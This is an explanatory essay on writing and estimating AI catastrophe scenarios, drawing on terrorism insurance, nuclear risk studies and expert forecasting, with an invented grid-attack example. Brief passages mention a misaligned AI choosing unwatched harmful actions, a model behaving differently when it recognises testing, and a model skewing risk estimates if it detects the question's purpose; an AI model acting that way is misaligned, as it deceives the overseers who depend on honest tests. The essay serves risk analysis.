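Planners can be just as precise about a deliberate attack that has never happened. The US Treasury runs a programme in which the government shares insurers' losses from terrorism. Every year it collects data from insurers, who must also calculate what they would have to pay after an invented attack. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) quotes the scenario from the 2024 data call. At 11 a.m. on Tuesday 19 September 2023, a car bomb explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta and scatters radioactive caesium. A light wind from the southwest carries the material about 10 kilometres, across an area whose boundaries the form describes. Insurers then estimate the property damage, the lost business and the claims from injured workers.

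The US Treasury writes a new scenario each year (Federal Register, 2026). In its *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026), terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo jet over a cluster of data centres in Virginia while disabling a large cloud provider with a cyberattack. Insurers must assume total property damage within 100 metres of the explosion, 50% damage between 100 and 300 metres, and 25% between 300 and 500 metres. They must also assume that a quarter of the cloud services return after 18 hours, half after 36 hours, three quarters after three days and all after a week.

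With these assumptions fixed, an insurer mostly has to check which of its customers are inside each circle and which depend on the cloud provider. Every insurer answers the same question, so the Treasury can compare the answers and add them up. Nobody knows how long a real outage would last, and losses could be far larger if it lasted a month, but readers can see the one-week assumption and change it. The Treasury asks only about losses, not about how likely the attack is.

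### Separating the writers from the estimators

Carpenter and colleagues want to make this kind of exercise routine for AI, with estimates of likelihood as well as losses. They divide catastrophes into three classes: observed events, events that someone has imagined but that have not occurred, and events that nobody has imagined. The 2015 blackout in Ukraine is an example of the first class, and a blackout caused by a criminal group with an AI model's help is an example of the second.

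An analyst who relies on the historical record sees only the observed events, and may assume that nothing worse than the worst of them can occur. Carpenter and colleagues call this the Lucretius problem, a name they take from the writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb. Their remedy is to move events from the unimagined class into the imagined one as quickly as possible, through a repeated cycle:

1. An agency, which could be an insurer, a non-profit organisation or part of government, writes one detailed catastrophic scenario.
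2. A separate group of underwriters, the people who price insurance, estimates its probability over a given period and the losses if it happens.
3. In the meantime, the underwriters update their estimates for catastrophes that have actually occurred.
4. The agency combines the estimates and publishes them with the scenario.
5. It writes a new scenario, and the cycle starts again.

The agency combines the estimates by adding up the expected loss from each event. Suppose known kinds of accident happen once every ten years and cost $2 billion each time. Suppose also that the underwriters give an imagined catastrophe a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and a cost of $500 billion. The known accidents contribute $200 million a year and the imagined catastrophe contributes $500 million, so an analyst who used only the historical record would miss most of the total. Carpenter and colleagues also allow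 for the chance that this analyst would have thought of the catastrophe anyway. If that chance is 20%, the average underestimate is 80% of $500 million, or $400 million a year.

The scenario writers and the underwriters are separate groups so that the underwriters can be sceptical. Someone who has spent weeks making a story convincing is badly placed to judge that it will almost certainly never happen. Separation could also help when a team whose product launch depends on a low estimate writes scenarios that are easy to dismiss. Separation does not help if the underwriters are as frightened as the writers. Carpenter and colleagues show that, in that case, one inflated estimate could push the total above the level at which a regulator would delay or prohibit the use of AI.

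Carpenter and colleagues make several simplifying assumptions in their mathematical model. They assume that catastrophes of each kind arrive at random and at a constant average rate, so one attack does not make the next more likely. They also assume that nobody forgets a scenario once someone has written it down, and that the underwriters' errors about losses average zero. They accept that the first assumption is unrealistic, because attackers who discover a new weakness may use it repeatedly and a failed electricity grid can disrupt financial markets. They think a more complicated model could deal with this.

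The assumption about errors is harder to fix, because no one can compare an estimated loss with a catastrophe that has not happened. If the estimates are roughly right, the model gives good reason to think that imagining more scenarios improves the total, but it provides no way to check the estimates. The written scenarios may therefore be more useful in practice than the total. An outside expert can find a mistake in a scenario, and people can act on the scenario before anyone agrees on its probability.

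### How many scenarios, and how severe

In the model, writing scenarios helps most in the early rounds, when ordinary analysts have noticed the least, and the agency should continue only while a new scenario is worth the effort. A developer can apply this by choosing scenarios that test different safeguards. Ten attacks that all depend on getting past the same filter add little beyond the first, while a scenario in which someone steals the AI model raises new questions. Anthropic, for example, describes eight pathways by which misalignment could lead to catastrophe.

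Scenarios that are too broad can hide the worst cases. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the 2023 British register rated the impact of cyberattacks on infrastructure, taken as a group, as "moderate". Yet the register gave a "catastrophic" rating to a failure of the national electricity transmission system, in which everyone without a backup generator would lose power instantly and without warning.

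Choosing the severity is more difficult. British planners exclude "highly unlikely extremes", which is sensible for a council preparing for floods, but in a disclosure about tail risks the same rule could remove the events that readers most need to know about. A developer could instead write at least two scenarios for each risk, one just above the severity threshold and one far worse, and explain what would have to change for the first to become the second.

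Whatever scenarios the developer chooses, readers may assume its list covers every danger. Britain's 2017 risk register included a severe influenza pandemic, but its scenario for other new infectious diseases assumed up to 100 deaths. COVID-19, which is not influenza, killed more than 200,000 people in the country. In 2024 the public inquiry concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The 2026 edition does not specify what would cause the next pandemic, and the government also prepares for consequences that many emergencies share, such as the loss of essential services. The register grew from 89 risks in 2025 to 95 in 2026, according to *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* by the BCI, a professional body for business continuity.

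A disclosure should therefore have a residual class for catastrophes that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues exclude this class from their estimates, and they warn that analysts who write many scenarios may become overconfident about how little remains. A developer can't describe such events, but it can report how often past incidents followed paths that were not on its list. If three of last year's ten most serious incidents did, the list is probably missing a lot. Without a residual class, the total for the written scenarios will look like the total risk, and the developer may seem to meet its risk tolerance when it doesn't.

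If the adversary is a misaligned AI system, it might choose harmful actions that people have not imagined, because nobody is watching for them. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios private for this reason, although secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to notice which scenarios are missing.

### How detail misleads

Adding details to a scenario can make it seem more likely while making it less likely. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published experiments on this error, which they called the conjunction fallacy. In the best-known one, they described an outspoken woman named Linda who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second answer can't be more likely, since every feminist bank teller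 is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it.

Professional forecasters made a similar mistake. At a conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second. Adding the invasion more than tripled the estimate, presumably because it gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension.

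Some critics argue that the students took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist, in which case their answers were reasonable. That may explain part of the result for Linda, but it can't explain the forecasters' answers, because each group of forecasters saw only one version. The wording of the question also matters. In another experiment, 65% of students gave a higher estimate for the percentage of men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for the percentage who had had a heart attack. When Tversky and Kahneman asked how many men out of 100 fitted each description, only 25% made this mistake.

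Adding detail to a scenario can greatly reduce its real probability. Suppose terrorists were certain to set off a radioactive bomb somewhere in the United States in a given year, and were equally likely to choose any of 50 cities and any day. The chance of a bomb in Atlanta on 19 September would be 1 in 18,250. An underwriter who took the Treasury's scenario literally should give it a probability close to zero, even if the general danger was high.

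A developer that wants to estimate both loss and probability should therefore use the detailed story to work out the consequences, and assign the probability to a broader class of events. It must specify which variations that class includes. The internal British guide does something similar when it explains that an emergency in a scenario set in London could also happen elsewhere, although the likelihood and impact may differ. The classes must not overlap, or the developer will count some events twice when it adds up the risk.

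Some details are worth keeping even though they make the scenario less probable. Carpenter and colleagues argue that a scenario helps with prevention only if it includes at least one point where a different action would have stopped the harm. Naming the safeguard that failed is useful because it gives the developer something to test, whereas a detail such as the colour of the attacker's car only makes the scenario more vivid.

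### The grid scenario, written twice

A bad disclosure might cover the hypothetical grid attack with one sentence: "The model could enable cyberattacks." This is true of almost any model that can write software, and nothing that happened later could prove it wrong. An electricity company couldn't tell from it whether to prepare for a stolen customer list or a week without power.

A better version, also invented, reads as follows:

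> Within twelve months of publication, a criminal group with a history of extortion but no expertise in electricity systems uses the model to attack a regional grid. The model does specialist work that the group could not have done without AI. The developer's filters fail to block the group's requests, and its monitoring fails to detect the group in time to stop the attack. The grid operator's own defences also fail. Most of the region loses power for at least a week, and more than 50 people die or suffer serious injuries as a result.

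The description of the group excludes state hackers, who may have their own experts and might need less help from the model. They belong in a separate scenario. So does a model that attacks the grid without human direction, and so does a group that uses a stolen copy of the model that the developer can't monitor. These exclusions show readers what an estimate for this scenario would leave out.

The sentence about specialist work lets investigators decide later whether a real attack matches the scenario. An attack would not match if the group used the model only to translate its ransom note. The scenario compares the group with one that has no AI at all, so it includes cases in which another company's model could have given the same help. An estimate of the scenario's likelihood would therefore not measure marginal risk.

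Each of the three failures is a point where someone could still prevent the harm, and the developer can examine each one separately. It can test its own filters and monitoring, but it needs the electricity company's help to judge the grid's defences. The casualty figure comes from California's law, but the week without power is more useful to a hospital, which can compare it with how long its generators would run. A six-day blackout would fall outside the scenario, but the developer should still report it.

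The scenario does not specify the region, the equipment the group attacks or the method it uses. Naming a region would make the event much narrower without changing what most readers need to do. Describing the method could help a real attacker, and hospitals and the public do not need that information to prepare for a week without electricity.

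## Estimating the likelihood of an event that has never happened

The grid scenario is precise enough that its likelihood can be estimated, but there are no past cases to count because it has never happened. Estimators can instead split the event into stages, consult experts and allow for mistakes in their reasoning. In the 1970s, nuclear engineers did much of this for reactor meltdowns. Their numbers were disputed, and AI developers can probably expect similar disputes over their own.

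### What a probability means for a single event

For a frequent event, a probability is roughly a rate. An insurer who estimates that drivers have a 1-in-100 chance of crashing each year can check the figure against thousands of drivers. But an attack on the grid in the next twelve months will either happen or not, and nobody can rerun the year to count how often it does. An estimate of 1 in 2,000 for such an event expresses a degree of belief. Someone who holds it should have no preference between winning a prize if the attack happens and winning the same prize if they draw the only red ball from a bag of 2,000.

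Subjective probabilities can be accurate. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, give the example of horse racing, where the odds at the start of a race are only the opinions of handicappers and gamblers but match the results remarkably well over time. But handicappers learn from thousands of races, and nobody has comparable experience of forecasting AI catastrophes. Lewis and colleagues accepted subjective probabilities as long as the estimator labelled them clearly, but advised extra caution where there was no experience at all.

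A developer often has to use such estimates anyway. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned of disaster in 1986 without any large statistical trials to draw on. It argues that when decision-makers cannot avoid a choice, and doing nothing is just another option, they must rely on imprecise and contested expert judgements.

A rough estimate is most useful when every value in its plausible range would lead to the same decision. If a developer tolerates at most a 1 in 5,000 chance of the event per year and the estimates run from 1 in 50 to 1 in 1,000, the developer needs stronger safeguards whichever estimate is right. If the estimates run from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, some exceed the tolerance and others don't, so the developer needs better evidence or a rule for acting without it.

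### How little a clean record proves

A few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that the risk is low, though developers may be tempted to cite them. If the yearly probability of a catastrophe is *p* and the years are independent, the chance of three years without one is (1 − *p*)³, which is 5% when *p* is about 63%. Three years without a catastrophe therefore exclude, at 95% confidence, only yearly probabilities above about 63%.

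| Years without the event | Yearly probabilities excluded at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | Above 63% |
| 10 | Above 26% |
| 30 | Above 9.5% |
| 300 | Above 1% |
| 15,000 | Above 1 in 5,000 |

For long records, there is a shortcut: divide 3 by the number of years.

Nuclear engineers could pool the records of many similar plants. By 1975, American commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without a meltdown, which ruled out only probabilities above about 1 in 67 per reactor-year. AI developers can pool their records too, but five developers with three years each without a catastrophe could rule out only yearly probabilities above 18% per developer, and only if all five posed a similar and constant risk. That condition doesn't hold, because a model from three years ago could do much less than a current one, so its safe record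 is weak evidence about the risk now.

The fact that an event has never happened is even weaker evidence of low risk for human extinction than for other catastrophes, because anyone alive to check the record will find no extinction in it, however large the risk has been.

### Splitting the event into stages

Even if an event has never happened, some of its parts may have. Engineers use two kinds of diagram to combine what they know about those parts. An event tree starts with an initial failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches forward according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with an unwanted result, such as the failure of emergency cooling, and works backwards to the faults that could cause it.

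An engineer can calculate the chance that two pumps both fail by multiplying their failure probabilities, provided the failures are independent. Two pumps that each fail 1 time in 100 will then both fail 1 time in 10,000. But if there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flood that disables both pumps, the chance of losing both is about 1 in 900, nearly all of it from the flood. Engineers call the loss of both pumps to a single event a common cause failure, and an estimator who overlooks one can be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

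The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was the first to apply these methods to an entire nuclear plant. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led about 60 people for three years. They used data on pumps, pipes, valves and human errors to trace thousands of possible accidents, and put the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. For the 100 reactors that the United States expected to have by 1980, this meant a 1 in 200 chance of a meltdown each year. Rasmussen's team thought these probabilities might be five times too high or too low. The executive summary compared reactors with other dangers, and put the chance that 100 reactors would cause an accident with 1,000 or more deaths at 1 in a million a year, the same as the chance that a meteorite would kill that many people.

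Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the commission appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis and colleagues praised the method and recommended using it more widely. They could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty, which it put at a factor of five. Their reasons included poor data, doubtful statistics and weak treatment of failures with a common cause. They also pointed out that no one can list every accident sequence.

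The reviewers' most damaging example concerned the control rods that shut a reactor down. Rasmussen's team wanted the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail. A single rod failed about 1 time in 10,000. If the failures were independent, all three would fail 1 time in a trillion. If one failure in a hundred had a cause that disabled all three rods, the figure would be 1 in a million. The team multiplied these two probabilities and took the square root, which gave 1 in a billion. An ordinary average would have given roughly 1 in 2 million, about 500 times higher. The team had no good reason to prefer its own method, and the reviewers wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind".

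Better data led to a smaller correction to the estimate for a related failure. After a test in Germany found that a reactor's whole shutdown system was not working, the commission's staff used 659 reactor-years of experience to estimate how often such a system would fail when needed. Their estimate was four to five times the figure in Rasmussen's study.

In January 1979 the chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress the commission's response. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. It told its staff to send the critical review to everyone known to have received the study. Staff could still use the numbers to compare designs if they took the criticisms into account, but not as the main basis for a decision. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a reply from the electricity industry's research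 institute, argued that if the study understated the risk, it did so by a factor of less than four, and that it probably overstated the risk.

Two months later, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. If the probability had really been 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of such an accident in 1,000 reactor-years would have been only 5%, and American plants had not yet run for that long. One accident can't prove the figure wrong, but it suggests that the true risk was higher. The rest of the analysis did much better. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Reactor Safety Study*, agency historian Thomas Wellock recounts that Rasmussen's team had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as major contributors to the risk, and both played a part in the accident. Regulators gradually returned to the method, mainly to decide what to inspect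 and improve.

In an AI developer's own analysis, too, the ranking of weak points is probably more dependable than the estimate of the total likelihood.

### The grid example in numbers

The invented grid scenario has four stages. Each probability assumes that the earlier stages have already happened.

| Stage | Probability |
|---|---|
| A criminal group tries to attack the grid with the model's help within a year | 0.2 |
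| The group defeats the developer's filters and monitoring | 0.1 |
| The intrusion into the grid succeeds | 0.1 |
| The harm passes the severity line, with a week-long blackout and more than 50 people dead or seriously injured | 0.25 |

Multiplying the four gives 0.0005 a year, or 1 in 2,000. That is two and a half times a tolerance of 1 in 5,000.

The table is useful even to a reader who rejects the result, because the developer, the electricity company and hospitals can each check the stage they know best. The first figure is the hardest to measure because it depends on what criminals want and how they respond to defences. Halving any one figure halves the total, so halving the share of groups that get past the developer's safeguards would lower the total as much as halving the chance of an attempt.

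Errors compound when an estimator multiplies several probabilities. If four probabilities multiply to 1 in 2,000 but each is too low by a factor of two, the true probability is sixteen times higher, or 1 in 125. An estimator can also make almost any event look unlikely by adding stages. Ten stages with a probability of one half each give a combined probability below 1 in 1,000, and readers may not notice that some stages were unnecessary or that attackers had another route.

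### The chance that the reasoning is wrong

Even a careful calculation gives the probability of an event only on the assumption that the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for argument error, the chance that it isn't. Let *X* be the event and *A* the claim that the argument is sound. Then:

P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not-*A*) × P(not-*A*)

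Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. A reader thinks there is 1 chance in 1,000 that its argument is flawed and, if it is, 1 chance in 1,000 that the catastrophe will happen. The reader's estimate should then be just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the argument would be a far more likely explanation than bad luck.

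A 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers would still go unretracted. They divide the possible errors into three kinds: a wrong theory, a poor model of the situation, and a mistake in the calculation. People make mistakes even in simple calculations that lives depend on; hospital studies suggest that 1% to 2% of drug administrations involve a dosing error.

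In the grid example, suppose there is a 5% chance that the reasoning is wrong, perhaps because the developer has misunderstood how criminals use the model. If it is wrong, the yearly chance of the attack is 2%. The calculation becomes:

0.95 × 0.0005 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001475

The total is about 0.0015, or 1 in 680, and about two thirds of it comes from the possible error. Refining the four original figures would therefore not help much, because the total would still be 1 in 1,000 even if they showed no risk.

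When a risk estimate is close to zero, uncertainty is more likely to mean that the true risk is higher than that it is lower, because almost any other value is higher. For an event with a probability near one half, the true risk could just as well be lower. For the same reason, argument error hardly matters for likely events, since it might change an estimate of 10% to 10.001%.

The 2% figure is a more serious weakness, because it is the probability of the event if the developer's own understanding has failed. At 0.2% the total risk would be about 1 in 1,700, and at 20% it would be about 1 in 95. Ord and colleagues accept that accurate values usually can't be obtained, but argue that crude ones are enough to show when a very low estimate is not believable. A developer with a 5% chance of faulty reasoning can't claim a risk of 1 in a million unless it also thinks the event's probability is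 below 1 in 50,000 when its reasoning fails.

A second, independent argument would help. Suppose another team reached the same estimate of 1 in 2,000 by a different method, also with a 5% chance of error. The chance that both arguments were wrong would be only 1 in 400, and the total would fall to about 1 in 1,800. This calculation requires the arguments to be independent, which they would not be if both teams relied on the same tests of the same filters.

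### Why averages mislead when losses have fat tails

The likelihood of passing the severity line doesn't measure how far past it the harm might go. In the last stage of the grid example, a blackout that kills 60 people counts the same as one that kills 20,000. A developer could add an average loss, but an average can be very unreliable when losses have a fat tail, meaning that extreme losses are rare but not rare enough to ignore.

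Suppose the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 100 people is 1 in 100, and that events ten times as deadly are a tenth as likely. The expected harm then depends on the largest event the analyst includes. It is about 4.6 deaths a year for events that kill between 100 and 10,000 people, 9.2 if the upper limit is a million deaths, and about 18 if the limit is the death of everyone on Earth. Past data won't resolve this, because there is a 74% chance that a thirty-year record would contain no such event and show an average of zero.

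*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that when losses have a fat tail, the tail describes what matters better than the average does. AI losses may well have a fat tail, although the evidence is mostly theoretical. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) shows in a simple mathematical model that if an AI system's behaviour changes suddenly once some quantity passes a critical level, small random changes near that level can produce fat-tailed losses. Nobody knows whether real systems work like this, which is another reason to give the likelihood at several levels of harm.

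### Asking experts

Tests can't provide some of the numbers a risk estimate needs, such as the chance that a criminal group will attempt an attack, so people have to judge them. Expert elicitation is a structured way of collecting these judgements. A facilitator usually asks each expert for a private estimate, lets the group discuss the reasons, and then asks again.

One of the largest exercises of this kind was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 80 specialists in subjects such as AI and biological risk, and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding results in earlier forecasting contests. They made estimates alone, then discussed them in teams, and could win prizes for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Because forecasts for 2100 can't be checked yet, the organisers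 also scored participants on how well they predicted other people's estimates.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap between the specialists' and the superforecasters' estimates of the risk of extinction. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the specialists' estimate is about 1 in 2,600 a year and the superforecasters' is about 1 in 20,000. The British limit for tolerable risk to a member of the public is 1 in 10,000 a year, which the risk of extinction would exceed by the specialists' estimate but not by the superforecasters'.

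There are reasons to doubt both groups' estimates. People who already worry about AI are more likely to specialise in its risks. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions whose answers were known within months or a few years, and may be less good at judging a technology without precedent. How the question is asked also has a large effect. When the institute surveyed members of the public about extinction, people who answered in odds after seeing examples of other rare events gave estimates many thousands of times lower than those who answered in percentages.

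By 2025 the institute could score some of the short-term forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the specialists an 8.6% chance, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across four questions about AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%. Across all the short-term questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants who did well were neither more nor less worried about extinction than the others.

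These scores are a reason to trust specialists somewhat more on how soon a model will have a dangerous ability. They don't settle how likely anyone is to die as a result, which also depends on defences and on what people choose to do. A developer that consults both kinds of expert should publish the groups' estimates separately, because a combined figure would hide their disagreement, which matters more than the average.

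### Methods that AI researchers are developing

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to turn such evidence into estimates. The experts did not agree on the best method, and the paper compares two main proposals.

The first method, from Malcolm Murray and colleagues in 2025, starts with scenarios. Analysts choose a representative attack, divide it into steps and use historical data to estimate the risk without AI. Experts then judge how much a model with a given score on a relevant test would change the estimates for each step, such as the number of attackers or their chance of success. Each expert gives a range, so a computer draws a value from every range, multiplies the values and repeats this thousands of times to find the spread of possible totals. A companion study applied the method to cyberattacks. In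 the grid example, the risk without AI would be zero by definition, because the scenario counts only attacks the group could not have carried out without it.

The other proposal uses a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows how the probability of each factor depends on others. This addresses a weakness in most current risk models, which treat the steps as independent even though an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection.

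In the grid example, suppose a fifth of criminal groups are highly skilled and have a 30% chance of defeating the safeguards and a 30% chance of breaking into the grid. The others have a 5% chance at each stage. The average is 10% at both stages, so an analyst who ignored skill would put the chance of passing both at 1 in 100. The correct figure is 1 in 50, because the groups that get past the safeguards are mostly the skilled ones. Using it would raise the estimated yearly risk from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000.

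However, a network needs many more numbers. If a factor depends on ten others, each either present or absent, those ten have 1,024 possible combinations, and experts would struggle to judge them all. A standard network also can't represent a loop in which attackers and defenders respond to each other. Some of the workshop's participants doubted that extra detail was worthwhile with so little data, since it can make a result look more accurate than it is.

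A third approach is less precise. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) have assessors examine an AI system's abilities, knowledge and access to the outside world, trace how each could lead to harm, and place likelihood and severity in broad bands, each spanning, for example, a factor of ten. They argue that engineers' usual methods don't suit AI well because nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and because the system may fail in new ways. Broad bands suit weak evidence, but an estimate near the edge of one band can easily move into the next. The grid estimate of 1 in 2,000, for example, would fall in the band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and allowing for argument error would move it up a band.

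None of these methods can yet be tested the way insurers test a flood model, by comparing its predictions with real floods. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model instead, for example by giving novice hackers access to an AI system and measuring how much further they get. They also recommend using several models with different assumptions. If they all show that better monitoring reduces risk more than better filters do, the developer can act on that even if the models' estimates of total risk differ widely.

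Jackson and colleagues also warn that many current estimates are lower bounds because they leave out some scenarios. A lower bound can show that a risk is too high, but not that it is acceptable.

Some researchers have used AI models to estimate risks in place of human experts, who are expensive and rarely understand both AI and the relevant field. In early results, the models' estimates often resemble human ones. But a model asked to judge the danger from AI could give a misleading answer if it detects the purpose of the question. A developer that uses estimates from its own model should say so and publish human estimates beside them.

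### Whether to publish the numbers

One argument against publishing a figure such as 1 in 2,000 is that it looks like a measurement. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, especially when people use them to compare different kinds of risk. Navaie argues that AI lacks the past data, well-defined failures and stable conditions that would make a specific numerical target meaningful.

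A published number can also influence later estimates even if it has no basis. In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a rigged wheel that stopped at either 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median answer was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw 65. If an arbitrary number can influence people's estimates this much, a developer's official estimate could easily influence those of outside reviewers. Reviewers should make their own estimates before they read the developer's.

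The nuclear study is an example of how numbers can be misused. When the final version came out in 1975, the regulator announced in a press release that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. Few readers could have known how much that figure depended on choices like the one about control rods.

But the same case is also the best argument for publishing estimates. Lewis's group could find the mistake about control rods because Rasmussen's team had written down its figures and method. If the team had only called the risk "very low", reviewers would have had nothing to recalculate. Releasing a model already implies that the developer thinks the risk is small enough. A developer that keeps its estimates private still relies on uncertain judgements, but prevents other people from examining them.

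The case for publishing is stronger, provided the developer also publishes the reasoning. A bare figure of 1 in 2,000 is hardly easier to check than the word "low", because a year without an attack would be consistent with both. The four stages behind the figure are much easier to check. For example, if testers got past the filters in half their attempts, readers would have good reason to doubt the figure of 0.1.

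### Ranges and bounds

Developers can give upper and lower bounds instead of a single number or no number. Lewis and colleagues preferred bounds when data were scarce and theories conflicted, and wanted analysts to carry the uncertainty in each part of a calculation through to the result. They added that bounds must be narrow enough to be useful; readers could learn nothing from the lower figure for the control rods, 1 in a trillion.

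Suppose the developer is 90% confident that each of its four figures for the grid is within a factor of two of the truth. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, they partly cancel out, and the 90% range for the combined estimate is about 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 500. If the errors have a common cause, such as a general underestimate of the model's abilities, the range is closer to 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 125, which is what the developer would get if all four figures were off by a factor of two in the same direction. The developer should explain which assumption it made.

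Neither range includes argument error, which adds about 1 in 1,000 on the figures used earlier. Adding it changes the narrower range to roughly 1 in 890 to 1 in 350, all of which exceeds a tolerance of 1 in 5,000. The new range looks more precise only because the calculation uses fixed values of 5% and 2%, and it would be much wider if the developer varied those too.

The upper end of the estimated range matters most when deciding whether to release a model. A developer could state that the yearly probability of the event is very unlikely to exceed 1 in 100. This is easier to defend than an exact figure, and critics can still test it. If the developer's limit were 1 in 5,000, it would then have to strengthen its safeguards, find independent evidence for a tighter bound, or admit that it is releasing the model without knowing whether the risk is within that limit.

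## Allowing for adversaries who adapt

The estimates for the grid example are based on a fixed chance that criminals will try an attack and a fixed chance that they will get past the safeguards. But criminals can study the defences and adapt. A better safeguard may stop them, discourage them or lead them to try another route, and a developer that ignores the last possibility will overstate how much protection it has achieved. A similar problem arises if the adversary is the AI model, because it may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

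### Why an attack differs from an earthquake

The chance of a large earthquake on the San Andreas Fault is the same whether or not Los Angeles strengthens its buildings, but the chance of an attack depends on what the attackers want, what they know and which targets look well defended. American airports began screening all passengers in January 1973, and hijackings fell sharply. In a 1993 study, the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found that other kinds of hostage-taking then increased, and that assassinations rose after the United States strengthened its embassies.

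Attackers may also switch methods because one fails. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in and around Tokyo, and apparently harmed nobody, partly because its anthrax was a harmless strain used in vaccines. The cult turned to the nerve agent sarin, and in March 1995 it killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo underground. Its record with biological weapons would have been a poor guide to how dangerous it was. But the cult made elementary mistakes, so it would also have been wrong to assume that it would always choose the best method.

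### The dispute over bioterrorism

Risk analysts argued about these problems after the US Department of Homeland Security completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in 2006. The department compared the risks from 28 biological agents, using a long event tree like the ones nuclear engineers draw. Some branches represented the terrorists' decisions, such as which agent to use and where to release it. Experts supplied probabilities for those decisions, and the model treated the decisions like equipment failures.

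In 2008 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, concluded that the department should not base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected the flaws. The committee's main objection was that the assessment did not account for how terrorists respond to defences. If the government stockpiles a vaccine against anthrax, terrorists may choose a different disease, but a model with fixed probabilities still uses the old share of anthrax attacks and so overstates the vaccine's benefit. The committee wanted analysts to work out what attackers would choose, given the attackers' goals and what they could see.

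The committee also objected that the department had reported each agent's risk relative to the others, which hid how large the risks were. AI developers can make the same mistake if they rank their risks without saying how large any of them is.

Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst on the committee, wrote a separate paper that year criticising a common formula that multiplies the chance of an attack (the threat) by the chance that it succeeds (the vulnerability) and by the damage. Suppose a building is equally likely to be completely secure or completely open, and attackers can tell which and attack only if it is open. The average threat and the average vulnerability are both 50%, so multiplying them gives a 25% chance of a successful attack. The true chance is 50%, because attacks occur only when they will succeed.

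Barry Ezell and four colleagues, one of whom worked for the department, defended probabilistic methods in 2010. They accepted that terrorists adapt, but argued that analysts could still use probabilities to express their own uncertainty about what terrorists will do. The alternatives also require judgement, since calculating an attacker's best move means first guessing what the attacker wants and knows. Ezell and his colleagues thought no single method was likely to be enough.

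In a 2011 reply, Cox and Gerald Brown, another member of the committee, argued that even perfectly calibrated experts can mislead defenders, because attackers may have better information. Suppose a defender has ten sites and correctly believes that each independently has a 10% chance of a serious weakness. An attacker who picks a site at random has a 10% chance of finding a weakness, but one who can inspect all ten first has a 65% chance. Brown and Cox recommended defences that would work reasonably well against attackers with many possible beliefs.

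Ezell's group was right that a more elaborate model doesn't remove uncertainty about attackers' intentions. A fixed probability can also fairly describe the risk under today's defences. But it fails when someone uses it to judge a change in those defences, as AI developers do whenever they estimate how much a new safeguard has reduced a risk.

### A stronger filter and a second route

In the invented grid example, a criminal group had a 0.1 chance of defeating the developer's filters and monitoring. Suppose the developer installs a stronger filter, which cuts this to 0.01. If nothing else changes, the yearly likelihood of the blackout becomes:

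0.2 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.00005

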